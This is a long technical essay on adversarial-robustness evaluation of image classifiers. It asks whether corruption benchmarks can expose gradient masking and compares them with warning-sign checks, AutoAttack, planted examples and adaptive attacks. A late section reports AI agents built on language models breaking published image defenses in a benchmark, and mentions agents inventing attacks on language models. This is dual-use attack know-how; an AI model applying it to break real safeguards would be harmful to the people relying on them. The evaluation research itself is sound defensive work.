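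Changing the network can have a larger effect. ResNeXt-50, a later design related to ResNet-50, has an mCE of 68.2, and the larger ResNeXt-101 has 62.2. Better clean accuracy explains only part of this improvement. Clean error falls from 23.9% for ResNet-50 to 22.9% for ResNeXt-50 and 21.0% for ResNeXt-101, while the relative score, which subtracts clean error, falls from 105.0 to 88.6 and 80.1. So the relative score can also improve a lot without any attempt to make the network adversarially robust.

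Rusak and colleagues compared several training methods, all on ResNet-50. One of these methods, AugMix, applies random chains of edits to each training picture and blends the results. The last column of their table leaves out the benchmark's noise types because some of the networks had trained on noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
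| Ordinary and stylized pictures | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus stylized pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Rusak and colleagues got a better result with Gaussian noise than Ford and colleagues had, and the improvement extended to corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, added noise to only half of the images in each batch and tuned the noise scale, whereas Ford and colleagues had trained from scratch with noise on every image. Carefully designed noise augmentation can therefore raise scores across the benchmark, and a tester might mistake that gain for general robustness.

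Training changes that involve no extra data can also raise corruption scores. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that a network's early layers represent corrupted images more consistently near the start of training than at the end. Returning those layers to an earlier state during training, then letting them change only slowly, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%. In the same comparison, VOneNet, which puts a module modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary network, reached 40.3%. Yang and colleagues' method targets natural corruptions, and the gain is not evidence that the network would withstand an adversarial attack.

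Test-time normalization can raise corruption scores without retraining. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages recorded from clean training images, and these averages no longer fit when every image is foggy or dim. Test-time normalization recomputes them from the corrupted images. This corrects for a change that a whole batch shares, whereas an attacker works out a separate change for each image.

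### What happened when researchers attacked these networks

Fischer and Alemi (2020) directly tested augmentation and scale in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. As baselines for a new training method, they trained six ordinary ImageNet networks of different sizes, with and without AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image edits. AutoAugment reduced a ResNet-50's error rate on the Gaussian noise corruption from 71.3% to 59.8%. They then ran targeted PGD towards randomly chosen wrong labels, for 20 steps with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The error rate was 99.9% both with and without AutoAugment. All six networks, including a ResNet-152 with layers twice the usual width, had error rates of at least 99%.

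A budget of 16/255 is large, and a small gain in robustness would not show up under it. Rusak and colleagues used much smaller budgets and did find a gain. Besides networks trained on Gaussian noise, they tested their own method, in which a second network learns the most harmful noise. This generator turns ordinary random numbers into noise of a fixed length, and the two networks train against each other:

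$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters and $p_\phi$ for the noise distribution it produces. Adversarial noise training is quite different from adversarial training with PGD, which searches for the worst $\delta$ for each image. The generator doesn't take the image as input, and it determines only the distribution from which $\delta$ is randomly sampled. In its basic version, it also generates the noise for each pixel independently, so it cannot produce spatial patterns.

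The next table shows their corruption scores alongside their results under two gradient attacks, PGD and a similar method called DDN. The last row shows a public ResNet-50 that other researchers adversarially trained.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | l2 attack, budget 0.12 | l-infinity attack, budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.4% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
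| Learned noise | 75.7% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Of these four networks, the one with the lowest ImageNet-C score is the most robust to attack and the only strong defense. At an l-infinity budget of 0.001, it lost 2 points of accuracy, while the network trained on Gaussian noise lost 47. This budget is only a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, or about a sixteenth of 4/255. The noise-trained networks still gained about 10 points over the ordinary one, so noise training seems to have moved the boundary a little.

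The half-space model predicts a larger gain in accuracy under attack. Learned noise raised the median length of Gaussian noise needed to fool the network from 39.0 to 136.7, a factor of 3.5. If the distance to the nearest errors had grown by the same factor, the network's accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.12 would match the ordinary network's at about 0.034. The ordinary network scored 75.2% with no attack and 41.1% at 0.12, so a straight line between these gives roughly 65% at 0.034, but the measured accuracy with learned noise was 50.1%. A straight line only roughly approximates the accuracy curve, but the shortfall is large and agrees with what Ford and colleagues found for noise augmentation.

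### A vision transformer with a narrow layer

In the clearest recent example, corruption accuracy rose by 27 points while adversarial accuracy hardly moved. The result comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), a study of why adversarial examples exist. It focuses on superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it has to store them in overlapping directions.

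A classifier's last layer shows how the overlap could help an attacker. The layer holds a direction $w_c$ for each class $c$ and scores the class by the inner product $w_c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the image. An attacker who wants to turn class $s$ into class $t$ can move $h$ along $w_t-w_s$. The score of any other class $\ell$ then changes in proportion to

$$w_\ell\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

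which generally isn't zero when the directions overlap. In a small artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks followed these overlaps closely. When they gave the network as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

For real images, they trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the last layer to represent the ten classes. A narrow bottleneck forces more overlap, but it also limits what the network can represent. To check whether the narrow networks were simply worse at everything, they measured accuracy on clean images, on CIFAR-10-C and under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, averaging over five training runs.

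| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Gradient masking only inflates robust accuracy, so it cannot explain the low scores in the last column. The attack budget is also only 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. So the widest network is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although it has the best corruption score of the four.

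Stevinson and colleagues point out that corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy. Clean accuracy accounts for essentially all of the rise, since the narrowest and widest networks both kept 87% of their clean accuracy on the corrupted images. A tester who looked at the relative loss would have seen no gain and drawn no false conclusion. Looking at relative loss would not have worked for the networks of Rusak and colleagues, where noise training raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 10 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

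The experiment is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. The widest bottleneck had room for all ten classes without overlap, yet the transformer was almost as easy to attack with it as with the narrowest one. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary for them.

### Defenses that inject noise

Noise-injecting defenses are the hardest case for the corruption test because the same noise can produce both real and false gains. A network trained with noise, in the image or in its internal signals, may learn to classify noisy images better. If the defense also adds fresh noise at test time, its gradients become stochastic, which can make robust accuracy look too high. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), the improvement from parametric noise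 injection, a popular defense, comes mainly from this kind of gradient obfuscation.

To estimate how much the noise can slow an attack, suppose that, for a given pixel, the random part of the gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the size of the average gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. The pixel moves the wrong way in 46% of steps, so on average it makes only 8% of the progress it would make without noise. Averaging 100 draws at each step gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 1,000 raises that to 99.9%.

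None of this affects the corruption score, which is computed without gradients. If a network with a noise-injecting defense does better on ImageNet-C, it really is better at classifying corrupted images, but this doesn't confirm its robust accuracy. For most other defenses, one might argue that higher accuracy on noisy images and a high score under PGD are unlikely to occur together unless the decision boundary has moved. With a noise-injecting defense, the injected noise can cause both without moving the boundary very far.

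Some of the adversarial gain may still be genuine, since randomized smoothing also relies on noise and comes with a guarantee. But the guaranteed radius is often small compared with the robustness claimed for defenses. The l2 radius of 0.23 in the earlier example is far below 1.74, the largest l2 norm a perturbation can have within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

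The method that Fischer and Alemi propose, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), is a good test of this reasoning because they claim both kinds of gain for it. The idea is to make a network discard whatever information about an image does not help to identify its class. In practice this requires a few changes near the end of the network:

1. Remove the final layer and treat the remaining output $f(x)$ as the centre of a cloud of possible representations.
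2. During training, add standard Gaussian noise $\xi$ to get $z=f(x)+\xi$.
3. Classify $z$ with a new final layer, which gives the true class a probability $q(y|z)$.
4. Learn a centre $\mu_y$ for each class, and penalize the network when $f(x)$ is far from the centre of its own class.

Once the second term has been averaged over the noise, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y|z)+\frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2\right]$$

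A lower $\rho$ pulls the images of a class closer together and so removes more of what distinguishes them. At test time, Fischer and Alemi turn off the noise and use $f(x)$ directly.

The corruption gains are fairly consistent. For a ResNet-50 trained without AutoAugment, CEB reduced the error rate on Gaussian noise from 71.3% to 65.4%, on frost from 68.3% to 65.3% and on motion blur from 66.3% to 64.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a network with a strong bottleneck had an mCE of 52.0, against 61.2 for one with a weak bottleneck. (These CIFAR-10 scores use a different reference network from the usual one. Both networks had also trained on brightness and contrast changes, so their scores are comparable only with each other.)

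More surprisingly, many CEB networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the budget that network had trained against. The CEB networks had seen no adversarial examples in training, and their clean accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, CEB raised a ResNet-152's accuracy under targeted PGD from 0.09% to 17.09%. ResNet-50 was too small to benefit in this way. The CEB version that had improved on noise, frost and motion blur still had an error rate of 99.4% under the attack, so Fischer and Alemi's own results include a corruption gain with almost no resistance to PGD.

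In Fischer and Alemi's CIFAR-10 experiments, the ordinary network kept 66% accuracy under an l2 version of PGD, while the adversarially trained one kept 45.7%. They conclude that adversarial training had failed to generalize to a new kind of attack. But when an undefended network seems more robust than an adversarially trained one, we should also suspect that the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

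Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) followed up this suspicion in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They trained CEB networks and ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, and some of the ordinary networks also beat the adversarially trained network's published accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Restarting PGD from more random points reduced the CEB networks' accuracy considerably, a sign that single runs were getting stuck.

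They then combined three stronger attacks with up to 200 steps and 10 restarts, using several loss functions. This left the ordinary networks with no robust accuracy. The CEB networks' robust accuracy varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the best network kept 15.8%. Plots of its loss around a test image showed large flat areas, where the gradient of the usual loss gives an attack little guidance. Fischer and Alemi had switched the noise off at test time, so randomness cannot explain the CEB networks' high scores under PGD, but such flat areas could.

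Korshunova and colleagues found similar problems with an older relative of CEB on MNIST. They attacked it using FGSM with a budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, which is enough to turn every picture a uniform grey. No classifier can beat chance (10%) on identical grey pictures, yet the networks scored higher, so FGSM had failed to find perturbations that existed. At a smaller budget of 0.2, PGD with enough restarts reduced accuracy to zero.

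Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the adversarial robustness of these methods. It remained unclear whether CEB gives any adversarial gain, because some CEB networks did clearly better than ordinary ones even under the strongest attack, and the team could not explain the variation between runs. The comparison with the corruption results is also indirect, because they used a smaller network than Fischer and Alemi had used on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it with attacks, not corruptions. The most likely reading of the two papers is that CEB does improve corruption robustness, but that most of its apparent adversarial gain is not real. Taking the ImageNet-C results as support for the PGD results in 2020 would therefore have been a mistake.

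### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

In 2019, Laugros and colleagues argued that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent attributes of a network. If they were strictly independent, a corruption score would carry no information about adversarial robustness and could not be used even as a warning.

The results for noise suggest that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are not fully independent. Adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on pixel noise, and training on Gaussian noise made a ResNet-50 somewhat harder to attack. Rusak and colleagues say that adversarial robustness does not imply corruption robustness, but that training for corruption robustness may slightly increase adversarial robustness.

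Results on fog and contrast are also evidence that adversarial and corruption robustness are not independent, because adversarial training reliably lowers accuracy on these corruptions. A network's adversarial robustness therefore helps predict its corruption results, but whether it predicts better or worse results depends on the corruption. These gains and losses can cancel when averaged over a benchmark, so the two kinds of robustness may look unrelated in the average score even though they are related on individual corruptions.

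The answer can depend on the measure, as a small medical imaging comparison shows. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four compact networks on seven sets of medical images, with 50 training images per class. They tested the networks on five kinds of corruption and under PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. By average rank, ZACH-ViT did best on corrupted images and ABMIL did best under PGD. But ABMIL kept the largest share of its clean performance on both tests, with 96% under corruptions and 30% under PGD, compared with 92% and 18% for ZACH-ViT.

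Four networks are too few to establish a correlation, and ABMIL had less performance to lose because its clean performance was weaker on most of the datasets. The gap between corruption and adversarial robustness is clearer than the ranking. Both networks kept over nine tenths of their performance under corruptions but less than a third under PGD. So even where the two kinds of robustness rank networks in the same order, a network can have a high corruption score although an attacker can usually fool it.

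## How do corruption tests compare with direct checks for gradient masking?

Direct checks give stronger evidence than corruption tests because they examine the attack behind a robustness claim or replace it with a better one. A successful attack within the perturbation budget refutes the claim for the images it fools, while a poor corruption score is only a reason to doubt it. But quick direct checks miss some masking, and a thorough attack takes skilled work for every new defense. A corruption test is therefore useful only if it detects masking that the quick checks miss or saves some of that work.

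### The five warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make researchers suspect gradient masking. None should occur if the attack searches well.

1. A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative attack such as PGD. PGD can correct its course at every step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck where no small step increases the loss.
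2. A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which can also use the gradient. A white-box attacker could always ignore the gradient and run the black-box attack, so the extra information should never hurt.
3. An attack with no budget limit fails on some images. This attacker may replace a panda with a picture of a fire truck, so a wrong answer is always within reach.
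4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If random points hit errors, the errors are common, and a gradient attack should have found them easily.
5. A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did, and many more.

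These signs prove different things. If FGSM, a black-box attack or random sampling finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the accuracy measured with PGD is certainly too high. If an unbounded attack fails, the attack is poor, but the failure doesn't show how many adversarial examples lie within the real budget. Accuracy that barely changes under a larger budget is the least conclusive sign. The MNIST network that treats each pixel as black or white, for instance, could really be about as robust to a budget of 0.2 as to one of 0.1.

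Random sampling is the check most like a corruption test, since neither uses gradients. Every error it finds is an adversarial example, because it stays within the attack budget, but it rarely finds one, so finding none is almost no reassurance. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is near a flat decision boundary that depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values, and the tester changes each value at random by up to 8/255. A typical random change moves the image only about 0.018 towards or away from the boundary. In 100,000 tries, the tester could expect to find an error only if the boundary were within about 0.08, while an attacker with the same budget can reach a boundary 1.74 away.

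Checking for all five signs takes little more than extra runs of existing attacks. Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks on adversarial training before the list appeared.

### A defense that shows none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking. Several later papers still treated the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

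Their example is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network every time it classifies an image. If $v_i$ is one of the network's internal values, usually a weight, the defense replaces it with

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of the values around $v_i$, and the network learns the strength $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. The defense's developers had reported none of the five signs.

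Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories, with and without the noise, and attacked it with a budget of 4/255. They computed gradients either from a single random draw or by averaging over 25 draws (the EOT method).

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, averaged | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | – | – |
| With noise injection | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

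Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy, but averaging the gradients showed that it had reduced accuracy by more than 6. The other four versions of the defense that Popovic and colleagues tried on this network also fell below the undefended baseline, as did all five at a budget of 2/255.

The table also suggests why the checklist did not detect the problem. PGD still did better than FGSM, as expected, because the noise only weakened the attack. A weakened attack can behave normally and still give a score 16 points too high. Accuracy stayed above zero because adversarial training had made the underlying network partly robust, and the noise did not undo all of that robustness.

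A corruption test might not have caught this either, since injected noise can also improve accuracy on corrupted images. In this case, the noise raised even clean accuracy by 4 points.

### AutoAttack and a randomized ensemble

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a package of attacks that needs no tuning. It combines versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and the Square attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. A model counts as robust on an image only if every attack fails. RobustBench bases its public ranking of defenses on AutoAttack scores.

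Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a simple model that defeats most of the package. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier, which they left unchanged. They trained this front end adversarially for at most one pass through the data, with updates so small that it learned to output images almost as it received them. Nothing in this design looks like masking, because every step is differentiable and the front end has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow.

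They also built randomized ensembles, which run each query through one of three such models at random. Since the front end barely changes the image, they could attack either version with a form of BPDA, or find adversarial examples for the classifier alone and try them on the whole model. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With the Square attack added | Adaptive attack |
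|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 75% | about 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three of these | 91% | not given separately | 70% | 3% |
| Classifier adversarially trained at 2/255, with front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three of these | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The ensemble in the last row has an AutoAttack score almost 20 points above the 71.1% of the best RobustBench entry at the time, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 18.2%. The samples were only 500 images, but the 99% margins of error, 2.5 and 3.6 points, are far too small to explain the gap. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but a researcher who runs AutoAttack on its own gets only an easily missed warning that the model is random, along with advice to use a version of the package without the Square attack.

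The front end misleads gradient attacks, and random switching between models makes it hard for the Square attack to detect whether a change has helped. Random switching alone does not defeat AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of adversarially trained networks without front ends, AutoAttack reduced the weakest ensemble's accuracy to 29%, close to the 30% its members averaged under ordinary PGD.

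The five signs would have been better at revealing gradient masking than AutoAttack's headline number. For single models, the Square attack beat the gradient attacks by a wide margin. Accuracy also stayed above zero when Boytsov and colleagues raised the attack budget to 1 for models with front ends, which allows any image. However, the randomness hides the first of these two signs. In the last row of the table, adding the Square attack lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points.

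Boytsov and colleagues' main experiments include no corruption benchmark, but we can roughly predict the result of one. The front end hardly changes the image, so the corruption score should be close to that of the classifier behind it. With an ordinary classifier, the score would not improve, which would correctly cast doubt on the claimed robustness. A classifier adversarially trained at 2/255 could easily do better than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C, as Kireev and colleagues' network did when trained at 1/255. A tester who compared the last ensemble with an ordinary network might therefore conclude that its robustness was genuine, although most of its claimed robustness was false.

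### Recognizable perturbations as evidence

Researchers have also used indirect evidence other than corruption scores. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere", in part because people could recognize what its adversarial changes depicted. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. Attacks on adversarially robust networks often produce recognizable changes like these, and the result also suggested that attacks could follow the model's gradients.

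The defense makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise to them, and randomly changes properties such as contrast and colour. It attaches a classifier to each of several internal layers and combines their scores with a rule called CrossMax. After some rescaling, CrossMax keeps only the third-highest of the layers' scores for each class, so a high score from a single layer cannot determine the answer. The claimed robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes.

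Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted how the loss changed around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random choices smoothed out most of them. The attack then used a plain average of the layers' scores in place of CrossMax when computing gradients, averaged over random draws, and tested the resulting images on the full defense. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell in stages:

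| Attack | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 34.6% |
| Gradients taken without CrossMax | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws added | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to about 11%. These figures come from 100 test images, repeated ten times, so they are uncertain by a few percentage points. Even the 500-step PGD attack, which required no knowledge of the defense, reduced accuracy much more than AutoAttack did.

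The argument from recognizable perturbations has the same weakness as the corruption test. Recognizable gradients are common in robust networks, but they don't guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues mention ME-Net, an earlier defense that also had interpretable perturbations and turned out to have little robustness. In this case, an unbounded attack could draw a cat, which was even a reason to rule out masking, since one of the five warning signs is an unbounded attack that fails.

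Zhang and colleagues did not test the defense on corrupted images. I expect it would do well on them whether or not it is adversarially robust, because the network is trained on images with added noise, lost detail and altered contrast. A good corruption score would then have supported the false claim, as the recognizable perturbations did.

Fort found that a serious bug in the critics' first attack allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Attacks therefore need checking too, which is fairly easy once the adversarial images exist. Zhang and colleagues now save the images and use a separate program to test them against the original defense.

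### What an adaptive attack requires

A defense's developers may run an adaptive attack and still miss the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often such evaluations fail, but the sample covers a much wider range of designs than Ford and colleagues' six.

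They needed no new attack techniques. One common error was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximize the wrong quantity. For example, an attack might push an image's internal representation as far as possible from where it started. It could succeed at this without changing the label, because the representation may move a long way without crossing the decision boundary. More steps and restarts do not help when even the best solution isn't an adversarial example.

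"k-Winners Take All", one of the thirteen, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. In some cases like this, Tramèr and colleagues found black-box attacks more useful than gradient attacks. They tried simple attacks first and added complexity only when those failed.

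Diffusion purification shows that gradient masking can persist for a long time in a popular defense. A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defense adds random noise to a picture, removes it with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. Its developers expected this to remove an attacker's changes as well. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu dispute this and attribute much of the defense's apparent robustness to faulty gradients and poor evaluation.

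Following a gradient through every step of purification takes a lot of memory, so researchers usually recompute parts of the process instead of storing them. Kassis and colleagues found errors in these gradient calculations. Rounding could make the recomputed steps differ from the original ones, many attacks averaged too few random draws, and some code ignored one of the ways the input influences the purifier. With these errors corrected, AutoAttack did significantly better than earlier attacks designed specifically for purification, so tailoring an attack to a defense does not guarantee that the attack is strong.

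Most earlier evaluations also purified each finished adversarial image only once. Suppose an image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications. The defense will usually pass a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. When Kassis and colleagues counted any failure among several purifications as a successful attack, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Part of this fall comes from the stricter definition of robustness. Athalye and colleagues used the opposite rule for random resizing, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten trials.

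A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness, but accuracy fell to around zero when Kassis and colleagues attacked with smoother changes that affect many neighbouring pixels. A test with Gaussian noise would probably still have favoured the defense, because diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise.

### Planting an adversarial example

Before treating an attack's failure as evidence of robustness, a tester can check whether the attack finds an adversarial example that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for each test image, using the defended network itself.

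1. Make many altered copies of the image. Some use only part of the budget, and at least one uses all of it.
2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the clean image and the slightly altered copies, and another for the copies that use the full budget. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
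4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the clean image. A copy that uses the full budget is an adversarial example by construction, so an adequate attack should find one.
5. Let a random search make about as many attempts, to check that the task was not too easy.

The early layers stay the same, so any gradient masking they cause remains. Very large outputs can also hide gradients, so Zimmermann and colleagues scale the new layer's outputs to match those of the old one. They require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images.

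Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, all of which stronger attacks can break. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In the evaluation of a 2021 defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let some of the network's settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues later ran the test on "Ensemble everything everywhere", whose original attack found only 60% of the planted examples.

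Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the label the model had predicted, even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

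A failed test does not show that the defense is weak either. Four of the thirteen stronger attacks also failed it, although they had broken the defenses. The test measures the quality of an attack, so a poor evaluation of a truly robust network could fail it too. The corruption test has the opposite limitation because it measures only a property of the network.

### Cost and what each result proves

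The table compares the methods. "Good" and "bad" are from the point of view of someone defending a robustness claim.

| Method | Cost | What a good result supports | What a bad result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five warning signs | A few more runs of existing attacks | The attack has no obvious fault | The attack is weak, or at least suspect |
| AutoAttack | One run of a standard package | Common attacks fail, which means less for random defenses | The images it fools have adversarial examples |
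| Planted example | A new last layer for each test image, then the original attack | The attack can find one kind of error in this network | The attack is probably too weak to support the claim |
| Adaptive attack | Expert work on each defense, and often heavy computing | Nobody has yet found a successful attack | The claim is false for the images the attack fools |
| Corruption test | One pass through a fixed set of images | The network copes with this damage, for whatever reason | Nothing certain, since robust networks can also do badly |

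Only a certificate, such as the one randomized smoothing gives for its voting classifier, proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance.

Corruption tests take roughly as much computing as a basic attack. CIFAR-10-C has 750,000 images to classify, while 20 steps of PGD on the 10,000 clean test images take 200,000 gradient computations, each needing a few times as much computing as classifying an image. Strong attacks on defenses that use randomness can take much more. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws at each, or up to 40,000 gradient computations per image, so attacking just 100 images could take 4 million.

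Corruption tests mainly save expert time, because running one doesn't require understanding how a defense works. Mistakes in an attack also can't affect the result. AutoAttack doesn't require that understanding either, and when it succeeds, it produces adversarial examples that anyone can check. A corruption test can be most useful where AutoAttack fails because of masking and randomness together, as with Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble of ordinary classifiers.

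### AI agents that attack defenses

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. AI agents, language models that can write and run code, have begun to cast doubt on this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 51 image defenses from published research, along with 24 cleaner versions written as exercises. An attack succeeded if it reduced a defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unmodified images.

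In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at the 2025 ICML conference, the best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defenses. Several agents together broke 37% of those defenses and 87% of the exercises. This gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working with messy research code. In the earlier version, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old release of the TensorFlow programming library. Some of the defenses already had published attacks, but giving an agent the relevant paper did not help it much.

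The earlier version also shows where the agents failed. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran 31 of the 51 defenses correctly, made 22 of them differentiable, and produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. When an attack could follow a defense's gradients but they did not lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. So these agents were weakest on gradient masking, the problem for which researchers had proposed the corruption test.

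An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so it makes sense to try an agent before relying on indirect evidence, even if most attempts fail. These results come from models released by the middle of 2025, so success rates have probably risen since. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to invent new attacks on language models, argues that automated attack research should now be the minimum standard for evaluating defenses.

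If an agent breaks a defense, the corruption score no longer matters for judging whether the defense is robust. If the agent fails, masking may have stopped it, so a corruption test can still provide some independent evidence. It is unclear how often masking stops current agents, since the 2025 results are the latest on image defenses.

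## How should a corruption test be run, and how far should it change one's mind?

A corruption test should compare a defended network with an undefended copy of itself, on identical image files, one corruption at a time. If the defense brings no improvement on noisy images, there is strong reason to doubt it. An improvement makes it somewhat more believable, unless the network trained on noise, in which case it would probably have improved anyway. Small choices about files, preprocessing and averaging can shrink or even reverse a result, so it is best to settle them before seeing any scores:

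1. Train an undefended copy of the network with the same design, data and length of training, and another copy whose only defense is noise augmentation.
2. List every distortion that each copy sees in training, and set aside some corruptions that none of them has seen.
3. Write down which corruptions the defense should improve, and how large a gain will count. Noise that changes each pixel independently is the safest choice.
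4. Test all the copies on the same files, with the same preprocessing.
5. Report clean accuracy, and accuracy on each corruption at each severity, before any average.
6. Compare both the accuracy on corrupted images and the loss from clean accuracy.

### The undefended copy

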